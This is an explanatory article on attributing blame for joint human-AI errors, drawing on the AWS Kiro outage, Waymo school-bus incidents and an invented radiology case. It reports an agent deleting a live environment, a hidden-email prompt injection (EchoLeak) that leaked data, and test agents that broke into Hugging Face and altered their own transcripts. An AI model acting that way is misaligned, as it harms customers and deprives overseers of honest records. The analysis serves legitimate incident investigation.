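# Attributing a joint human-AI error to one contributor after the fact

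## What a joint error is and what is being asked about it

A joint error is a bad outcome that both a person's and an AI system's behaviour contributed to. For example, a doctor accepts a program's wrong reading of a scan, or an engineer lets a coding program act freely on a live system and it deletes something customers need. Attribution means finding out afterwards which contributor caused the outcome, or how much each one contributed. The possible contributors are the human user, the AI system, and the organisation that built, configured or deployed the system.

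An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, led to a public dispute of this kind. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system used by AWS customers had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. A coding agent is a program that can take actions for its user as well as write code. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which the service ran. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

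Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manually typed commands.

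Both accounts can be true. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and the broad permissions would probably have done no harm that day if the agent had made a more cautious choice. The outage then needed both causes, so naming one doesn't rule out the other. Amazon's point about other tools is fair, but it concerns outages of this general kind and leaves open whether the agent's choice was necessary for this one.

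"User error" is also vaguer than it looks, because Amazon did not say in its statement whether the person who set up the role was also the person who used it.

### How people and AI systems share the work

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and a human decides. Kiro's own developers work this way when something breaks at night. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent investigated an alarm and wrote up a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The engineer on call read the brief, made the decision and typed one sentence. Errors arise in this arrangement when the person follows wrong advice or overrides correct advice. The person's chance of catching bad advice depends a good deal on what else they look at. An engineer who reads only the finished brief sees little that would reveal that the agent had wrongly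 ruled out a hypothesis.

Amazon had a second incident of this kind in March 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's retail website suffered four high-severity failures in a week, one of them lasting six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but that reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the failures involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The company's own account therefore includes an old wiki page, a bad inference by the AI tool,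 an engineer who acted on it, and a system that failed to contain the damage. The inference seems to be one of the causes, unless "cause" here means only whatever made the failure so large.

Elsewhere, the AI decides most cases itself and refers the doubtful ones to a person. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) models a system in which the AI produces an answer and a measure of its confidence. A confident answer becomes the final decision, while an unsure one goes to a human reviewer, who sees both the original data and the AI's output. An error can occur because the AI is confidently wrong and no person checks the case, or because the AI refers the case and the reviewer gets it wrong. Whoever set the confidence threshold for referral is also a candidate cause, at least of the errors that no human saw.

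*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. The human clearly made an error, but the car's own cameras were facing the same bus, and someone designed the system so that one wrong answer could override them. The board is investigating and had not determined a probable cause when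 it published this account.

Kiro's December outage is an example of another arrangement, in which the AI acts and a human supervises. The agent may take a harmful step that the supervisor approved without reading, or that needed no approval because the supervisor had told the agent to stop asking. The agent's permissions may also be broad enough for one bad step to do serious damage. Supervision is often limited in practice. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Changing a tool's settings can also change the arrangement. Kiro's user decides on each action if Kiro asks first, but may only watch, or not watch at all, after turning those requests off. An investigator therefore needs to know how the tool was set up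 at the time, not just its default settings.

In all of these arrangements, people end up answering for "the AI's part", since nobody can discipline Kiro or send it a bill. Responsibility for what the AI did wrong falls on the developer who trained or programmed it, the organisation that deployed it, or the person who configured it. In the AWS case most of these were Amazon or its staff, since Amazon built Kiro, used it internally and employed the engineer. Part of an agent's bad choice might still trace back to another firm, because in August 2026 the AI models that Kiro runs on included some from outside developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Somarouthu. But "user error" and "AI error" were largely two descriptions of trouble inside one company. The choice between them still matters commercially, because Amazon sells Kiro to others. It may also matter to the staff. The company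 had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of the tool, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so an engineer might reasonably ask whether the error was altogether the user's. Where a hospital buys its software from a vendor, the choice between the two labels shifts responsibility from one organisation to another.

### Cause, fault and what to change

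People who ask "whose error was it?" may want to know what caused the outcome, who was at fault, or what somebody should now change. These questions can have different answers, and much of the AWS dispute comes from treating them as one question. "User error" sounds like a finding about cause, but it also implies that the user fell short of some standard.

Someone can be part of the cause without being at fault. Whoever wrote Amazon's wiki page may have written it correctly, years before the facts changed. Fault without causation is also possible, and Qi, Schölkopf and Jin build it into their rules. When a human working alone would also have made the wrong decision, they hold the human reviewer responsible if the AI referred the case. If the AI did not refer it, they hold the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism responsible, even though a referral would have changed nothing. They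 concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that a responsible AI system should always consider whether asking a human could help. That is a defensible view of fault, but it would be wrong as an account of what caused the outcome, and the law has its own tests for connecting the two.

The question of what to change is separate from the questions of cause and blame. After the December outage, AWS made a second person's review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder thought this did not fit well with the claim of user error. That inference seems weak, because a second reviewer is a sensible guard against mistakes by either an engineer or an AI agent. The best remedy may be a safeguard whose absence was nobody's fault, which is one reason investigators who want to prevent a repeat often set blame aside. Knowing the cause still helps them.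 *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) answers the complaint that questions about past causes are pointless because nobody can change the past, by arguing that the answers can give indirect evidence about future policies.

### One event and many

Explaining a single outcome is a different task from estimating how often a contributor fails. Statisticians call the first a question about the "causes of effects" and the second a question about the "effects of causes". *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it had caused their own diabetes (specific causation). Pfizer won. The court held that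 the women had not established even general causation for the three lower doses, though it was willing to consider the question for the highest one.

Success on the general question would not have settled the specific one, because some people who take a harmful drug would have fallen ill anyway. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) makes the same point about diet, which may raise blood pressure across a population without contributing to a given person's high blood pressure. Courts mostly hear expert evidence about groups, and according to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), such evidence bears at best indirectly on an individual case.

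Waymo's failures to stop for school buses show how far the two tasks can diverge. Its cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin since the autumn of 2025, and the company traced the behaviour to its own software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a release dated August 20 had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software would sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and move the car on to clear the road. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The January case would have looked the same to a bystander, but on the board's preliminary account, the car drove on after a human gave it a wrong answer.

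A count of passed buses therefore does little to explain why one car passed one bus, and a single wrong "No" is very little evidence of how often remote assistants are wrong. The regulator needs to know both. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

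### An invented case, and some terms

Real incidents rarely come with the numbers that a calculation needs, so it helps to have an invented one that does. A patient's scan shows a cancer. An AI system wrongly marks the scan as normal. A radiologist, hurrying, looks at the scan and the mark and agrees, and the patient goes home undiagnosed. Suppose that for scans like this one we know how often the cancer gets missed under each combination of behaviour, where "AI right" means that the system marks the scan as suspicious:

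| Probability of a missed cancer | Radiologist hurried | Radiologist careful |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| AI right | 0.20 | 0.10 |

These figures are hypothetical. The actual case belongs in the top left cell. The bottom right cell matters too, because even a careful reader with a correct mark misses one such cancer in ten, and this patient's might have been one of them.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An example is "If the AI had marked this scan as suspicious, this radiologist would have caught the cancer." A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. If the example is true, the AI's wrong mark was a but-for cause of the missed cancer. The radiologist's hurry may have been another, since an outcome can have any number of but-for causes.

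A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of the things that produce it. Here one equation would give the AI's mark as a function of the scan, and another would give the radiologist's verdict as a function of the scan, the mark and the radiologist's pace. The equations also include unrecorded background factors, such as how well this radiologist spots tumours of this shape. To work out a counterfactual, an analyst first uses what happened to narrow down what those background factors could have been. The analyst then changes one thing, such as setting the mark to "suspicious", and recalculates the variables that depend on it, keeping the background factors the same so that the answer is still about this patient and this radiologist.

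"Had something been different" is incomplete without saying how it would have been different. The *baseline* is the behaviour with which a contributor's actual behaviour is compared. It might be perfect conduct, typical conduct, or the conduct that some rule requires, and the choice can decide the result. Waymo's car was one of six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin that morning. Compared with the other five, it did nothing unusual, and it had at least stopped first. But it failed to meet the standard set by Texas law, which requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin make the baseline explicit by measuring an action's blameworthiness as the amount by which it raises the probability of the bad outcome compared with a stated reference action, or as zero if it does not raise it.

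But-for reasoning breaks down under *overdetermination*, where either of two faults would have been enough to produce the outcome alone. Suppose the Waymo car had still had the old software flaw in January, and the flaw would have made it pass the bus whatever the assistant said. Suppose also that a wrong "No" would have made even a car without the flaw pass. Correcting only the answer or only the software would not have stopped the car, so neither fault passes the but-for test, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nothing caused the car to pass. Philosophers have struggled with a closely related problem, preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome but another would have produced it if the first had not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, preemption led David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation is the best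 known, to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory.

*Interaction*, where the effect of one contributor's behaviour depends on what the other does, is more common and easier to overlook. A wrong mark from the AI may do a lot of harm when the radiologist has no time to look twice, and much less when the radiologist does. How much harm the AI's mistake did then has no single answer until somebody specifies which radiologist was reading.

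## Securing the record of what each contributor saw and did

An investigator can establish whether the radiologist in the invented case was hurried or careful only if the reading left some trace. The same is true of what the AI marked and what was on the screen when the radiologist agreed with it. Much of this evidence is soon lost or altered, because vendors update software, companies delete old logs, and people remember events differently once they know the outcome. Investigators therefore need to preserve the evidence before they form a theory of who caused what.

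### What to preserve

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records help to identify which causes. They divide the causes into system factors, such as training or the developer's standing instructions, contextual factors, such as a vague request or a broken tool, and "cognitive errors", by which they mean observable slips such as overlooking a file. Their list covers the AI's side in detail. Adding the human's side gives something like this:

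| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and log of recent changes | Which system was this, and had an update just altered it? |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Did the organisation's own instructions encourage the error? |
| Full input, including any files or web pages the AI read | Did the AI receive bad information, or misread good information? |
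| Tool calls, with their inputs, results and errors | Did the AI choose badly, or did a tool fail? |
| Permissions and approvals | Who made the action possible, and did anyone agree to it? |
| The screen as the human saw it | Could the person have noticed the problem? |
| Timings | Was there time to check, and who reached a view first? |
| Edits and overrides | Did the person change the AI's answer, and for better or worse? |

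Records of tool use need to be detailed because different failures can have the same result, such as a deleted database. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving agents, distinguishes a tool that malfunctions from an agent that picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong inputs or uses tools in the wrong order. An agent can also faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user, so the record has to include who asked for what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for such logs, suggested that both the organisation deploying an agent and the companies providing its tools could keep them. An investigator could then check one log against the other.

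EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates how little outsiders can conclude without these records. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the prompts and the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Even these records might not settle the question, since a reasoning trace doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer.

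A log can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial tasks and described several ways the project's own logs could be misleading. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) of zero, although the program had never sent that setting. When the program could not find a valid decision in the AI's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A hospital could easily have the same problem if its software enters "normal" whenever the AI fails to return a result. The log of the missed cancer may then attribute a wrong reading to an AI that never read the scan.

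### Running the AI again

An investigator may want to rerun the AI from the recorded situation, to confirm what happened or to try a different input. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of AI agents, gives four conditions for an exact replay. The task, code and settings must be the same as before. The ordinary software around the model must respond the same way whenever it receives the same inputs. The recording must include everything else that affected the run, such as each model response, tool result and scheduling decision. Finally, the replay program must check that it returns each recorded result at the right point and in answer to the same request.

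The program plays back the model's recorded answers instead of running the model again, so the model doesn't have to behave the same way twice. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, did this with six recorded agent failures, using simulated model calls, and got identical results in 20 repetitions. They could also play back some steps while running others with new code, to test whether a repair would have prevented the failure, which is useful when the software around the model may be at fault. But playback depends on a full recording. In *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that only two of ten tasks involving tools ran to completion, because the system played back the model's answers but not the tools' responses. According to *Proof of Execution* (2026), even a faithful replay is only consistent with the recorded context.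 It doesn't show that the outside world is still as it was.

Playback also can't show what the AI would have done with a different prompt or a clearer scan. Testing that requires running the model again, and a new run often differs from the original even when the input is the same.

One reason is that language models normally choose each word partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A server processes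 several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. The tiny difference that results may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and every token after that can differ. The company's researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which agreed only for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

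The recorded settings may not be much help either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that some newer models may not accept the setting at all, although a model running by itself on a local machine with a fixed seed (the number that starts off the random choices) did replay exactly. The image-reading program in the invented case would probably be easier to rerun, because such programs don't usually generate text word by word, and the same version will normally give the same mark to the same file.

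That version may no longer be available, though, possibly because of the incident itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI deactivated the research model that most of the agents ran on and restricted access to it. As a result, investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, could not query the main model involved (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

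Changes in outside data can be more misleading than a missing model. If somebody has since corrected the outdated wiki page behind one of Amazon's failures, a live rerun will produce good advice and make it look as though the AI tool never made a mistake. An investigator can avoid this by giving the agent the stored page instead of the current one. But a rerun agent may request something the original never did, and Khatchadourian points out that the investigator then needs some rule for what to send back.

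If the AI's run can't be repeated exactly, investigators can instead run it many times and count how often the error recurs. The result can depend on whether they count final decisions or the steps leading to them. One agent in Khatchadourian's study made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of its cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the data, but only one included a call to escalate the matter to a human. For a joint error, whether the AI alerted anyone could matter more than what it decided. A few reruns without the error don't clear the AI, either. If it makes a given error one time in ten, it has a 73% chance of not repeating it in three reruns and a 43% chance of not repeating it in eight.

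### What the human saw

The AI's side is still much easier to record than the human's, because everything that reaches a model passes through software that can keep a copy, while no software can copy what a person noticed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system captured every expected call to a model, although it obtained only about 65% of the evidence its test scenarios required.

A hospital's viewing software can record when the radiologist opened the scan, which images appeared and when the report went out. A viewing time of twelve seconds means little without the same radiologist's usual pace on similar scans, because it may reflect either hurry or an experienced reader's normal speed. A time of two minutes is also ambiguous, since the radiologist might have been studying the scan carefully or taking a phone call.

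Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention, but people can look at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into chest scans that radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Hospitals also rarely track eye movements in routine work.

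Carmakers have gone further, with cameras that follow the driver's face and sensors that detect hands on the wheel. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's help, treats a driver as available if at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. This is a reasonable test of whether somebody is awake in the driver's seat, but poor evidence that they had noticed a lorry ahead. The regulation also requires a data recorder, which stores when the system went on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. Those entries can show whether the driver or the system was supposed to be driving at a given moment, but not what the driver saw.

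What the display showed should be recorded as carefully as the person's attention to it. A hospital that stores the AI's mark, but not how the software presented it, can't later establish whether the mark was prominent or hidden behind a menu. In the Waymo school bus case, an investigator would want to know what the remote assistant in Michigan could see before answering "No", and for how long, but the car's own footage doesn't show this.

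Ordinary system logs also leave out much of how people and AI systems divide the work, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. The paper proposes recording when authority passes between them, where a person is supposed to check the AI, how misunderstandings are resolved and who was responsible for the final decision. Such records would have helped establish who was in charge of Kiro's changes. They would help the radiologist less, because a logged approval shows only that somebody clicked a button.

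The rest has to come from testimony. The radiologist may report something no log contains, for example that they noticed a shadow but trusted the mark. But they will be speaking after learning that the patient had cancer, and their job may be at stake. An early statement, taken before the radiologist has seen the AI's log, is probably more reliable than a later one.

This imbalance can bias a finding in either direction. The log may show the AI's wrong mark but no trace of the human's lapse, which favours the human. Or it may show that the AI followed its instructions at every logged step, and the investigator may then explain the outcome by assuming that the person wasn't paying attention.

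### How long the records last

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it, and share redacted versions in incident reports. Storage costs money and full logs contain private information, so they suggest a limited initial period, with possible extensions for investigations, and longer periods for risky uses such as agents with access to users' accounts. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If such a customer kept no logs of its own, there might be no record of the AI's behaviour.

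The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and credit decisions and AI in some regulated products. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*).

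None of these duties applies yet. An amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, starts them on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the later date would probably apply to the software that missed the cancer. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

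Six months is short for a missed cancer, which may not come to light for a year or more. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a hospital would have trouble defending the six-month minimum for cancer screening. The Act is vaguer about what the logs must contain. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. The amendment also lets the AI Office, an EU enforcement body, order companies to retain data, but this power mainly covers systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and would not normally apply to a hospital's scanning software.

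### Whether the record is reliable

Whoever holds the records is often a possible contributor to the error, and the parties may dispute the evidence, as Tesla and crash victims' lawyers did over one car's data. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for tracing AI agents in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces *tamper-evident*, meaning that any later change would be detectable. NovaFabric, which is meant to fill this gap, digitally signs the record of a whole session and adds a trusted timestamp. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. In the project's tests, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering tried.

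Whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record, and no later check will detect it. If the hospital holds the key, the seal does little to reassure a patient who suspects the hospital. An independent timestamp helps more, because the hospital would have had to falsify the log on the day of the scan, before anyone knew there was a mistake to hide.

The AI system may interfere with the evidence too. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered some of the transcripts it examined. The transcripts also had ordinary gaps. Most were missing a small amount of activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate ones.

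The quantity of evidence was also a problem. METR's team of three had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and warned about the results. The model made errors that the team did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The team did not catch it lying but could not rule that out, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They still thought the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

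For a joint error, the sympathetic reading is perhaps the most worrying of these faults. Random mistakes may partly cancel out, but an AI that tends to favour the agent will keep shifting blame towards the human. Somebody should at least read the original passages the finding depends on.

### Which gaps are fatal

If the hospital has lost the AI's mark, nobody can tell whether the patient's case belongs in the "AI wrong" or the "AI right" row of the invented figures, so there is no basis for blaming the missed cancer on the AI. Running the same version of the AI on the stored scan might recover the mark, but if that version is also lost, that part of the attribution is impossible.

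Losing all evidence of the radiologist's pace does less damage. In the invented figures, a wrong mark triples the probability of a missed cancer whether the radiologist is hurried (from 0.20 to 0.60) or careful (from 0.10 to 0.30). So the investigator can still report that the AI's mistake tripled the risk, but can't say whether hurry contributed.

Attributing the error to the person or the AI therefore requires, at a minimum, a record of what each had to work with, what the AI produced, what the person saw of it, what the person then did, and the order of these events. The order matters because if the radiologist had settled on "normal" before the mark appeared, the mark can't have caused that verdict, though a correct mark might still have changed it. When an agent acts on its own, as Kiro can, the record must also include its permissions and approvals.

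A missing seed, temperature or reasoning trace usually only weakens the finding. The investigator can still see that the AI's answer was wrong, and can estimate how often the system makes that error by running it repeatedly. If the model has been retired, a similar version may give a rough idea, though it might lack the flaw that caused the error. Without eye tracking or viewing times, the investigator can still draw on the radiologist's testimony and the department's usual practice. Nothing can replace the scan itself, because without it nobody can check whether the tumour was visible.

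## Testing what would have happened if one contributor had acted differently

Once the record shows what the AI and the radiologist each did, an investigator can ask whether the radiologist would still have missed the cancer if one of them had acted differently. The simplest method is the but-for test, which medical malpractice law also uses. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out that establishing fault in malpractice law requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care.

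### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose we know with certainty what it takes to see this tumour. One possibility is that the radiologist misses it only if the mark is wrong and the reading is also hurried. Either a correct mark or a careful reading would then have been enough for the radiologist to see the tumour, so both faults are but-for causes of the miss.

But the tumour may be so faint that the radiologist needs both a correct mark and a careful look to see it. Either fault alone is then enough to cause a miss, so the case is overdetermined and neither fault passes the test. The vendor can truthfully say that its software's error made no difference, and the radiologist can say the same about hurrying. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses a starker case, in which two assassins shoot a victim and both bullets pierce the heart at the same time.

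The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator vary other facts as well. On their definition, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out, a factor is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some variation on the case, called a *contingency*, in which the outcome depends on the factor. Removing the factor there removes the outcome, and keeping the factor keeps it.
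3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

For the faint tumour, the contingency used to test the wrong mark is a careful reading. A careful radiologist would have missed the tumour with the wrong mark but seen it with a correct one, so the wrong mark is a cause. The hurry is also a cause, because with a correct mark the radiologist would have seen the tumour if they had not hurried, but still missed it if they had.

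Letting the investigator vary other facts could easily make everything count as a cause, so the second condition has a further restriction. Chockler and Halpern explain it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, even though the shattering would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. This is because the definition also requires the result to hold when the investigator puts back facts about what actually happened, and one of those facts is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

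The method identifies a single throw as the cause only if the model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. In a cruder model, which records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. An investigator can make the same mistake with a scan by leaving out of the model whether the radiologist reached a verdict before the AI's mark appeared.

### Degrees of responsibility

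Chockler and Halpern also use the definition to calculate a factor's *degree of responsibility*. It is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

| Structure of the case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of the wrong mark | Degree of the hurried reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
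| Either fault enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

These degrees are not shares of the blame, because they don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 2 when the miss needed both faults, and to 6 in the close election. They also fall as more things go wrong. Suppose that catching the tumour also required a second reader, and that nobody had assigned one. Any one of the three faults would then have been enough for a miss, and each would have a degree of 1/3 instead of 1/2. That is a correct measure of how far each fault was from being decisive. But it would be perverse to judge the hospital by it, because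 every extra failure would make the existing ones look smaller.

Degrees of responsibility also don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. If only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A radiologist's degree of blame would depend on how likely they thought the mark was to be wrong.

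Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, have built these ideas into software for investigating accidents among AI agents, robots and human supervisors. They use a later version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets the investigator hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. The investigator therefore cannot assume a careful reading that did not happen, and the cause of the faint-tumour miss is the two faults together. Du and Chen then divide 1 by the number of factors in the cause plus the number of facts held fixed. This again gives 1/2 to each fault when either was enough, and 1 to each when the miss needed both. They state that the degrees "need not sum to one". An omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, counts as a factor like any other.

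Before reporting a cause, the software reruns the incident without it and checks that the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set amount. The check is exact only if every component can repeat its behaviour exactly, which a human supervisor can't do. The software can remove the supervisor's message from the record, but an investigator needs another way to estimate what the supervisor would have done next.

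### Calculating a counterfactual

In practice nobody knows in advance whether it takes one fault or two to miss a particular tumour. At best, the investigator has frequencies like those in the invented table, where a hurried radiologist misses 60% of such cancers after a wrong mark and 20% after a correct one, while a careful radiologist misses 30% and 10%. To get from these figures to a claim about this patient, the investigator needs a structural causal model and the three steps outlined earlier, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

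A simple model is enough for this case. In it, each tumour has a hidden visibility between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the radiologist misses the tumour if its visibility is no higher than the figure in the relevant cell of the table. A hurried radiologist with a wrong mark then misses the 60% of tumours with a visibility of 0.60 or less, which matches the table.

1. *Infer the hidden conditions.* The hurried radiologist missed this tumour after a wrong mark, so its visibility must lie between 0 and 0.60.
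2. *Change one action.* Set the mark to "suspicious", and leave the visibility and the radiologist's pace as they were.
3. *Recompute the outcome.* The radiologist would now miss the tumour only if its visibility were 0.20 or less. That covers a third of the range from 0 to 0.60, so the probability that a correct mark would have saved the patient is two thirds, or 0.67.

The same steps give 0.50 for a careful reading. The inference step is needed because this radiologist has already missed this tumour once, which suggests that it was harder to see than most. An investigator who skipped that step would look up the cell for a correct mark and a hurried radiologist, find that radiologists catch 80% of such cancers, and might wrongly conclude that a correct mark would have saved this patient with a probability of 0.80.

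The model also gives the probability that the case has each of the structures described above:

| Visibility | Probability | What would have prevented the miss | Degree of the wrong mark | Degree of the hurried reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 1/6 | Nothing that either party could correct | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1/6 | Only both corrections together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1/6 | A correct mark, but not a careful reading | 1 | 0 |
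| 0.30 to 0.60 | 1/2 | Either correction | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the rows, the expected degree of responsibility is 0.75 for the wrong mark and about 0.58 for the hurried reading. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar graded score for models that contain probabilities and calls it "model-relative". The two averages here are also model-relative, because the visibility model is only one of many that match the table.

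### Why the data do not settle a single case

In 100 patients with scans like this one, a hurried radiologist would miss 60 cancers with wrong marks and 20 with correct marks. The visibility model assumes that those 20 are all among the 60, because they are the faintest tumours. Correct marks would then have prevented 40 of the 60 misses, which gives 0.67.

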